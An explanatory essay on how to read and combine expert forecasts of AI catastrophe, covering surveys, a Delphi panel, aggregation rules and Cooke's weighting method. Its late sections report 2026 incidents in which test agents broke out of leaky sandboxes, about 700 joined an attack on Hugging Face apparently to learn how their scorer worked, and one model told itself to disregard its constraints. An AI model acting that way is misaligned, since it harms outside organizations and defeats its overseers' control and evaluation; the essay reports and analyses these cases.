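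AI progress on the benchmarks has been faster than people like the sceptics expected, which weakens one of their reasons, that dangerous AI will not arrive until after 2100. The results barely affect the claims that people will learn to control AI or that killing everyone is hard. By 2025, sceptics who relied mainly on slow progress should therefore have become more worried, but those who relied on the difficulty of killing everyone had much less reason to.

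### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

Since summer 2025 the Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its survey of April and May 2026 repeated a question from the first survey about how important AI will be by 2040. Answers are on a ten-point scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

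According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts who answered both times raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

The superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than the experts do. The panel considered AI that could outperform 90 per cent of professionals at almost every non-physical job, at up to five times the cost. The median forecast in both groups was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel and the tournament had different experts, so the reversal may partly reflect who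 took part.

Progress may already be overtaking these forecasts too. The panel predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The experts predicted 3.4 hours and the superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

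This survey included no estimate of extinction risk, so it can't show whether the old gap has closed. Agreement about timing would not necessarily close it. In 2023 the sceptics and the concerned gave powerful AI almost the same chance of arriving by 2100, but their median estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than a hundred. In the 2026 survey, 58 per cent of experts and 70 per cent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but somebody could expect that and still put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent.

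### What people say on a podcast

Few experts will spend weeks in a moderated argument, but many have explained their views in public. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. The models broke each speaker's argument into five kinds of premises: statements of current fact, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and value judgments. They then compared the optimists' arguments with the pessimists' to find pairs of claims that could not both be true.

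On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly over forecasts and over cause and effect, and rarely over current facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both think human extinction would be unacceptable, and they agree about the present state of the technology. They disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. The arguments about AI companions were more about values and what counts as genuine human connection.

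The result fits what the adversarial collaboration found, but the method has several weaknesses. The speakers are guests chosen by one interviewer. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the language models had to supply. Value judgments were the kind of premise most often left unstated, at 42.5 per cent, so the finding that values matter little to the dispute about extinction depends partly on how accurately the models filled them in. As a safeguard, two people checked the extracted arguments for thirty speakers. The categories have also changed since an earlier version of *Why They Disagree*, which had only four.

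The number of comparisons can also mislead. The models classified 82 per cent of 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk as having contradictory conclusions. But those pairs combine only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, so one badly extracted argument could affect a hundred comparisons.

Across all the topics in the interviews, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. The difference is real but small, and gives little support to the complaint that only pessimists rely on long chains of theory.

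The method could help find experts who agree for incompatible reasons. Koçak and colleagues looked for disagreement by pairing optimists with pessimists, but comparing two optimists, or two pessimists, in the same way would show whether their reasons can both be true. The method can't show whether a single speaker is consistent, because the models fill in missing premises on the assumption that the speaker means to be coherent.

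## The survey of 1,580 AI researchers and the rules for combining their answers

Few experts explain their reasons at the length that the tournament's participants did. Most give a survey one number, and someone else combines the numbers into a headline figure. If three experts put the risk of catastrophe at 1, 10 and 25 per cent, the standard methods of combining their answers give results between about 2 and 12 per cent. Each method relies on an assumption about where the experts' opinions came from, but survey designers rarely collect that information.

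The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has questioned AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest results. It came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

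Nobody knows what the 90 per cent of invited researchers who did not respond think. Respondents gave, on average, an 18 per cent chance of extinction or something comparable. If the average among those who did not respond were 5 per cent, the average for the whole group would be only about 6. The survey's average could also be too low. AI Impacts thinks the sample has too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

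Self-selection can change the answers a great deal. At a public event at Harvard, the audience answered an adapted version of the same extinction question before the speakers began. Their average was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The researchers who reply to an AI Impacts email are surely more typical of their field than that audience was of the public, but we can't tell how much more from a 10 per cent response rate.

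### What the researchers said about extinction

The general version of the question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent. AI Impacts also combined the answers to three versions of the question, from 1,489 people in total. Of these people, 51 per cent gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave a chance of at least 25 per cent.

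The question combines two outcomes, so somebody who expects people to lose control of their future but live comfortably could give the same answer as somebody who expects everyone to die. Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey* described the 2023 results as full of contradictions, and a reader pointed out in reply that one of the extinction questions covered only the next 100 years, while another had no time limit.

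The median estimate of the risk doubled in a year, from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in the latest survey, but the researchers' opinions probably changed much less. The average rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 as soon as slightly more than half of them say 10 or above. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent already did, depending on the wording of the question.

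In the first survey, in 2016, researchers divided a probability of 100 per cent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5 per cent for the extremely bad outcome, with extinction as the example. Researchers' concern about extinction therefore predates ChatGPT.

Despite their high estimates, the researchers did not agree about what to do. Asked what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one, and 29 per cent the current one. Opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but it asked different people different questions.

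Respondents also worried more often about false information than about extinction. Some 83 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about false information, such as deepfakes, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. A person can consistently put a risk at 10 per cent and still worry more about something that is already happening.

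### Two almost identical questions, 56 years apart

In the survey, some researchers forecast when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2042. Others forecast when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance only by 2098. Both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anyone employed them to do it. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 56 years later.

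*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) had already reported this gap in the 2023 survey, where the dates were 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart.

The gap between the two dates doesn't show that any researcher's beliefs are inconsistent, because AI Impacts randomly assigned people to either the question about tasks or the one about occupations. In 2023, for example, 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents answered the question about tasks, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and a separate, smaller group answered the one about occupations. The questions have stayed nearly the same since 2016.

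Nearly all of the gap must come from the questions themselves, not from disagreement between two camps of experts. Respondents were assigned a question at random, so the two groups should have held much the same opinions beforehand. AI Impacts doesn't know exactly why the gap is so large, but the questions differ in more than the word "occupation". Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question came after questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and picturing a surgeon at work may make full automation seem harder than picturing "tasks" in general.

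The method of calculation also adds some uncertainty. Half the respondents estimated the probability of reaching a milestone by certain years, and the other half estimated the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. AI Impacts then fitted a curve to each person's few answers and averaged the curves. A date as distant as 2098 depends partly on the shape of those curves.

A speaker can therefore cite the same survey to show that experts expect powerful AI soon (2042) or that they don't (2098). The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this sensitivity to wording among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. A more honest summary treats the two questions as two attempts to measure the same thing. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* did this with the 2023 data and found a 20 per cent chance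 of full automation by 2048 and 80 per cent by 2103.

The wording of the extinction questions seems to matter less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that everyone who completed the survey was asked two of four versions of a question about outcomes like extinction. In 2023, three versions had a median answer of 5 per cent and the fourth had a median of 10 per cent. Even if the wording has little effect, the answers could still be inaccurate.

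### What AI researchers know about AI safety

A researcher who builds image classifiers may never have studied whether people could control a machine more capable than themselves. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several terms from AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. This is the idea behind Bengio's argument, made at the time of the Munk Debate, that a machine might try to stay in operation whatever its goal. Fifty-eight per cent gave one of those two answers for "scalable oversight", which means ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

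The experts who knew least about AI safety concepts were the least worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the arguments than from rejecting them.

There are good reasons to doubt that explanation. Knowing about instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated (0.23) with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated. It accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. Some of the correlation may reflect the safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms and were the most worried. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety. When Field gave participants a short passage to read, in most cases a warning about AI or technology,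 their opinions hardly changed. In the adversarial collaboration described earlier, weeks of reading didn't change the median sceptic's opinion either.

The most worried participants, in turn, were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. These results suggest that someone who publishes at a leading AI conference is an expert on how current systems work, but not necessarily on whether future ones will be safe. An earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found that they were moderately familiar with AI safety, but it asked about the subject in general, and it is easier to claim some familiarity with a subject than with a particular argument in it.

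Field also asked about experts' reasons, which AI Impacts mostly didn't. Forty-two per cent agreed that powerful AI is too far away to worry about, 37 per cent that future AI will be a tool without goals of its own, and 35 per cent that people can always turn it off. Experts who agreed with one reason not to worry tended to agree with others, so many sceptics may have another argument if one fails. But their answers might also all come from a general feeling that the danger is exaggerated, in which case evidence against one reason should make a listener doubt the others too.

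### A panel that saw each other's reasons

A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds. Experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel came from 37 countries and included people from universities, industry, government and civil society.

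Each expert rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24 kinds. For 18 of these risks, the average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10 per cent if organizations and governments took no additional precautions. The highest was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The panel thought reasonable precautions would lower that to about 12 per cent, but the description of these precautions was deliberately brief, so experts may have had different ones in mind.

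These figures look far more alarming than AI Impacts' 10 per cent, which covers a much longer period. The main reason is that the panel used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses would count, and Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about the risk of extinction from these figures.

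Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how likely it was that at least one of the risks would lead to catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer that this combined probability is high. It depends on how the risks are related. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent likely if the risks were independent, but only 10 per cent likely if they all came from the same underlying failure.

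Sharing reasons helps expose incompatible ones, because an expert who is confident because they expect AI to be far away can learn that a colleague is confident because they expect it to be obedient. But after three rounds of sharing, the experts' answers are no longer independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement would have been at the start.

### Four ways to combine 1, 10 and 25 per cent

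The Delphi figures are simple averages, while AI Impacts' 18 per cent is an average and its 10 per cent is a median. An example with three experts is enough to compare these rules with two others. The experts put the risk at 1, 10 and 25 per cent, a spread roughly like the survey's. The other two rules use odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The three experts' odds (*o*) are 1 to 99, 1 to 9 and 1 to 3.

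| Rule | Formula | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃) / 3 | 12% |
| Median | the middle answer | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | *o* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × *o*₃)^(1/3), then *p* = *o* / (1 + *o*) | 6.7% |
| The same, extremized by 1.5 | multiply ln *o* by 1.5, then convert back to a probability | 1.9% |

The linear pool is the right rule if one of the experts has the correct probability and the listener has no idea which. It then treats each expert as equally likely to be right, but a listener who trusts some experts more can give them more weight. The pool's weakness is that its result always lies between the lowest and highest estimates, even when the experts have separate evidence that together should lead to a probability outside that range.

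Anyone who uses the median assumes that extreme answers are more likely to be mistakes than insights. If the most worried expert raised their estimate from 25 to 90 per cent, the median would still be 10. This protects a survey from people who misread the question or answer as a joke, but it also discounts anyone who has discovered something alarming.

Taking the geometric mean of odds means averaging the logarithms of the odds. The rule makes sense if every expert is trying to measure the same thing and is as likely to overstate the odds by a given factor, such as three, as to understate them by that factor. It also handles new evidence consistently. If everyone learns something that doubles the odds of catastrophe, the result is 12.6 per cent whether the experts update before the listener combines their answers or the listener combines them first and then updates. The linear pool gives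 20 per cent if the experts update first and 21.4 per cent if the listener combines first.

The drawback of this consistency is that one very confident expert can outweigh the rest. The least worried sceptic in the adversarial collaboration put the risk at 0.0001 per cent. If that person replaced the expert at 1 per cent, the linear pool would barely change, from 12 to 11.7 per cent, but the geometric mean would fall from 6.7 to 0.33 per cent. If any expert answered zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the others answered.

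Extremizing assumes that each expert has only part of the evidence, like the separate witnesses in the first section. Suppose three doctors start from even odds that a patient has an infection, each runs a different test, and each concludes that the chance is 70 per cent. Each test multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the three together give odds of about 12.7 to 1, or 93 per cent. Multiplying the average logarithm of the doctors' odds by three gives the same result. If all three had seen only the same test result, the right factor would be one, which means no extremizing.

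A factor of 1.5 is a compromise between these cases. In political forecasting tournaments, researchers have improved on plain averages by using questions with known answers to choose the factor, but no such questions exist for AI catastrophe.

The direction of the adjustment is also an assumption. Extremizing normally moves a figure away from 50 per cent, which is sensible if the experts started there. But suppose all three experts started at 1 per cent, before they looked at any evidence about AI. The first found no reason to change that estimate, the second found evidence that raised it to 10 per cent, and the third found separate evidence that raised it to 25 per cent. Combining their evidence gives odds of 11 to 3, or a risk of about 79 per cent. The belief that experts have separate evidence can therefore justify a figure far below any average of their answers, or one far above all three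 answers. We can't tell which applies here, because the survey doesn't record where anyone started.

### Why incompatible reasons rule out extremizing

Expert A in the first section gives powerful AI a 90 per cent chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. Expert B, without a fallback, puts these chances at 10 and 90 per cent. Both report a 9 per cent risk, and extremizing that by a factor of 1.5 lowers it to 3 per cent. This reduction comes from treating their agreement as a sign that two sets of evidence point to safety.

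To see whether they do, we can instead combine the evidence behind each answer. We assume both experts started from even odds on both questions and then studied separate evidence. The table compares the pair of A and B with the pair of A and another expert who reached A's opinions independently.

| Experts, both reporting 9% | Powerful AI arrives | Control fails | Risk after combining the evidence | Risk after extremizing the verdicts |
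|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and another expert like A | 98.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 3% |
| A and B | 50% | 50% | 25% | 3% |

Extremizing moves the risk in the right direction, though not quite far enough, when the two experts share A's reasons, but it moves the risk in the wrong direction when their reasons conflict. In that case, A's evidence that AI is coming cancels B's evidence that it isn't, and B's evidence that people can't control it cancels A's evidence that they can. This leaves us ignorant about both questions, which implies a risk much higher than 9 per cent. The two averages compared in the section on the Munk Debate differ for the same reason.

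The 25 per cent figure depends on the starting odds and on the two questions being separate, so the calculation doesn't prove that it is the real risk. But it does show that nobody should extremize a set of verdicts before checking that the reasons behind them are compatible. This applies to pessimistic verdicts too. If two people both say 91 per cent, one because machines will rebel and the other because obedient machines will serve murderers, their agreement doesn't justify raising the estimate to 97 per cent.

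Extremizing is not always appropriate for experts with compatible reasons either. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration mostly had reasons that could all be true, but they had read the same essays and questioned the same specialists. The Delphi panelists had seen each other's reasons. In both cases, extremizing would count some of the same evidence more than once.

### Cooke's method: weighting experts by test questions

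All these rules treat the experts as equally good. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to find out which experts are better and published a full account of it in 1991. His method, now usually called the classical model, is the best-known form of performance weighting.

The organizer first collects test questions about quantities in the experts' own field. The organizer knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, one that it is equally likely to be above or below, and one that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. The experts also give three such numbers for each question the organizer actually wants answered.

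The three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true values should fall in these ranges. The calibration score measures how plausible it is that the expert's real rates are those four, given the results. Let *N* be the number of test questions, *s* the share of true values that fell in a range, and *e* the share expected there. The organizer works out

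2*N* × (the sum over the four ranges of *s* × ln(*s* / *e*))

and looks up how often a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least that large by luck, using a standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). That probability is the score.

An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so a second score, for information, is higher for narrower ranges. The organizer sets a background range for each question, wide enough to include every expert's answers. If *b* is the share of the background range covered by one of the expert's four ranges, the information score is the sum of *e* × ln(*e* / *b*) over the four ranges, averaged over the questions.

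Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the organizer chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. The final answer is a linear pool with these weights. An invented example with 20 test questions shows how this works.

| Expert | True values in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
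|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.2 | 0.74 | 55% |
| Ben | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 45% |
| Carl | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 2.5 | 0.0004 | 0% |

Half the true values fell outside Carl's ranges, when only a tenth should have, although his narrow ranges make him sound the most impressive. Ann gets a little more weight than Ben, who is perfectly calibrated but vague, because she is twice as precise and only slightly overconfident. Calibration usually matters most because calibration scores can differ between experts by a factor of thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than a few times.

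The Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat began erupting in 1995. The scientists monitoring it disagreed about what it would do next, and officials had to decide which areas to evacuate. Willy Aspinall, a British specialist in volcanic risk, used Cooke's method to combine their judgments, and scientific advisers went on using it for years. Geoff Wadge and Aspinall reviewed the forecasts from 1997 to 2011 and found that more than 80 per cent of the forecasts that bore on people's lives did better than a simple reference forecast. This record shows that the advice was useful, but they didn't compare the method with equal weights, so it doesn't show whether the weighting was the reason.

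Weights chosen to fit a set of test questions will do well on those questions, so a fair comparison with equal weighting has to choose the weights using some of the questions and test them on the rest. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen did this with 14 studies and found no clear advantage for performance weighting. Abigail Colson and Cooke reported a comparison of 33 studies in 2017, choosing the weights with 80 per cent of the test questions each time. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. If the two methods were equally good, there would be only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of so many wins.

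On the questions held back, performance-weighted forecasts were only about 75 per cent as well calibrated as equally weighted ones. They scored better overall because they were about twice as informative. That trade-off suits an official who needs a usable range for next month's ash fall. It is less suitable for a catastrophe that nobody could recover from, where false precision may be worse than vagueness. Cooke also has an obvious interest in the result, though he and Colson reported the weakness themselves.

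### What could the test questions for AI be?

The volcanologists' test questions were about volcanoes. The closest equivalents for AI are the many existing forecasts of benchmark scores. The yearly survey that Epoch AI analysed has the relevant aim of tracking whether AI research is starting to automate itself, but benchmark questions only test how well an expert predicts what AI will be able to do. In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on extinction, so weighting experts by their benchmark forecasts might change the extinction estimate very little, or change it for no good reason.

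Better questions would cover each part of the argument separately. For arrival, the organizer could ask about benchmarks and about how much real work companies hand over to AI. For control, the organizer could ask about the results of safety tests that laboratories have finished but not yet published. A security test in July 2026 would have made an excellent question if somebody had asked in time. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages during the test, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. An expert who would have been 95 per cent sure that fewer than ten agents would join deserves less weight on control, however well they predict mathematics benchmarks.

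A third set could cover how people respond, such as how many days a company takes to withdraw a faulty system or how often regulators act on a warning within a year.

Each expert would then have three weights, which might be high for arrival and very low for control. These weights would be based on evidence, whereas a listener otherwise has to guess how much to trust an expert on each part. Combining the answers part by part would also avoid treating experts as agreeing when their reasons are incompatible.

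No test question can involve a machine more capable than everyone testing it, so an expert who predicts perfectly how today's systems misbehave could still be wrong about a system that hides its behaviour. Volcanologists face a mild form of this problem because the worst eruptions are the rarest, but they can study deposits from old ones. Good scores would justify trusting an AI expert's predictions for the next year or two, and less and less after that. Organizers would also need to know who gave each answer, but most surveys promise anonymity.

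### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on estimates of AI's existential risk. They considered three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do, but nothing similar to an AI catastrophe has happened. The second is to calculate from well-tested laws, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgment. Good forecasters earn trust by being right about many similar events, which is impossible here, so Narayanan and Kapoor think a numerical estimate makes a guess look like a measurement.

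The journalist Amanda Shendruk made a similar complaint after the head of alignment science at Anthropic wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that such a figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Her article also shows how easily such figures are distorted, because it repeats his estimate as a chance of destruction "by 2030" instead of within a decade.

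The researchers who ran the 2023 survey wrote that experts' forecasts are not "a reliable guide to objective truth", though they can be one piece of the puzzle, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages from their Delphi study as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. They then observe that many risk frameworks would call a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. Those frameworks were written for risks that engineers can estimate from failure data, so the comparison treats a summary of beliefs as if it were a measured frequency.

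One reply is that if nobody can justify an estimate of 10 per cent, nobody can justify 0.1 per cent either. A government that does nothing because it considers the risk negligible is therefore relying on an equally weak estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since they also reject low estimates as a basis for policy. But then the unreliability of the estimates can't be a reason to act as though the risk were zero.

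Another reply is that avoiding numbers makes misunderstandings worse, while a stated probability is at least clear enough to dispute. Rabi had to press Fermi to learn that by "remote possibility" Fermi meant ten per cent.

The strongest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may build should give them reasons they can examine, and a median expert estimate of 10 per cent is not such a reason. People on Montserrat had to leave their homes based on expert judgment, but those experts had answered test questions and could point to a smoking volcano. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risks, such as better defences against cyberattacks, which help even if AI never poses an existential threat.

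How much the unreliability matters depends on the policy. Suppose a precaution would reduce the risk of catastrophe by a tenth and cost as much as losing 0.1 per cent of everything at stake. It is worth taking if the risk is above 1 per cent, since a tenth of 1 per cent is 0.1 per cent. All four rules for combining the experts at 1, 10 and 25 per cent give more than that, so a government could go ahead without deciding which rule is right. If the precaution cost five times as much, the risk would have to be above 5 per cent. The linear pool, the median and the geometric mean are all above that threshold, but the extremized figure of 1.9 per cent is not, so the government would have to find out whether the experts' reasons were independent and compatible before it could use their numbers.

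## Autumn 2026: how an outsider can judge experts who disagree about AI

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken into real organizations during tests. By September, researchers were arguing in public about whether AI could kill everyone within ten years. Outsiders had no test scores to help them weight these experts' views, and often didn't know what evidence each expert had seen.

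The systems were agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. In September, OpenAI announced more cases, including one in which an unreleased model had instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints", according to Scripps News.

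Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces posts in which he accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build machines that improve themselves. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, agreed. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

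Several well-qualified people disagreed. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, said that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, said that policy needs measurable evidence. Yann LeCun, who had argued against Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio in the Munk Debate, said he wasn't worried "at all" about extinction.

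### What the incidents changed

Yann LeCun explained the break-ins by saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" but the sandboxes (isolated environments for testing) "were leaky and horribly designed" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

He may well be right about the sandboxes, but his explanation weakens one of his reasons for confidence. In 2023 he argued that engineers could run early systems in isolation, find the faults and correct them. He now says that leading companies failed to isolate their systems. He can reply that competent engineers would have succeeded, but then safety depends on every such company employing competent engineers.

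His other claim, that the agents did what they were asked, is less reassuring than it sounds. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the test's scorer worked. Bengio worried in 2023 about this kind of behaviour, in which a machine does something harmful because it helps with an ordinary goal.

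The incidents also weaken a common argument for optimism, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, that companies watch their systems closely enough to prevent a catastrophe. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

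The incidents barely affect other reasons for confidence, because the agents' attacks on computers provide little evidence about whether AI could kill people on a huge scale, how slowly society will adopt it, or whether human-level AI is near.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, compared the incidents to the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979. According to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), he thinks the equivalent of Chernobyl could follow in 2026 or 2027, perhaps as a worldwide power cut or an attack that stops payments for a week. He expects people to recover from it and doesn't call himself a doomer. The comparison understates OpenAI's failure, because the containment building at Three Mile Island kept most of the radioactive material in.

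People can learn the same thing from the incidents and still disagree about extinction. Suppose two people both raise their estimate of the chance that control fails from 10 to 30 per cent. If one thinks 1 per cent of such failures would end in catastrophe, their estimate of the total risk rises from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. If the other thinks half would, theirs rises from 5 to 15 per cent. Both estimates triple, so the gap between them grows from 4.9 to 14.7 percentage points.

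### The arguments, as an outsider hears them

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Outsiders find it hard to judge experts' arguments because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only a specialist can check them. He suggests judging indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a weaker sign, because a trained debater can give them without knowing much.

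The exchange in Scripps News shows how this test can mislead. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project said that a superintelligent AI might trick somebody into making a deadly virus. Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, answered that making one takes many delicate steps and that one mistake can ruin the result. Khlaaf said that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that he feared an AI that "does not need to take our nukes" because it could develop its own weapons.

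Soares answers every obstacle by saying that a smarter machine would find another way. That answer would fit any obstacle, so it isn't evidence that he knows more about viruses or reactors. Xing calls this kind of reasoning "handwaving". Soares still has a point, since anyone can predict that a chess champion will beat them without predicting the moves. But that prediction relies on the champion's past wins, and no machine has a comparable record of overcoming the whole world. The underlying disagreement is about how capable AI will become and how far intelligence can make up for missing equipment and time.

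Khlaaf demands claims that people can disprove, which are difficult for both sides to provide. Survival to 2036 won't refute Hubinger, who may have thought it almost 90 per cent likely, and only a catastrophe could refute LeCun. Outsiders can more easily judge smaller claims that specialists in other fields can check, such as how hard a virus is to manufacture. Xing deserves more weight than Larsen on that question, but his doctorate in microbiology gives him no advantage in predicting how capable AI will be.

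Isolation reassures Khlaaf only as long as operators keep AI out of nuclear systems. She pointed out that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive, which shows that isolation helps but can fail if a person carries something in. According to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, she also warned that using AI models to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures. She doubts the evidence for extinction, but it would be wrong to count her as agreeing with LeCun that there is little to worry about.

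### When another expert adds evidence

Zeteo listed nine researchers and executives who had raised the alarm within 72 hours. How much more convincing is that than one? Suppose expert X accepts a claim H, and then expert Y accepts it too. Goldman shows that the strength of their combined evidence is:

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

Here X and Y stand for the first and second expert's acceptance of H, and the second fraction measures the evidence that Y adds to X. If the second expert is just as likely to follow the first when H is false as when it is true, that fraction is 1 and Y adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

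For example, suppose X accepts H 70 per cent of the time when H is true and 30 per cent of the time when it is false. A listener who began at even odds should be 70 per cent confident in H after hearing X accept it. Suppose Y then accepts H too. If Y follows X 80 per cent of the time whether or not H is true, the listener should stay at 70 per cent. If Y checks X's reasoning, and so follows X 80 per cent of the time when H is true but only 60 per cent when it is false, the listener should rise to 76 per cent. If Y is as accurate as X and independent of X, the listener should be 84 per cent confident.

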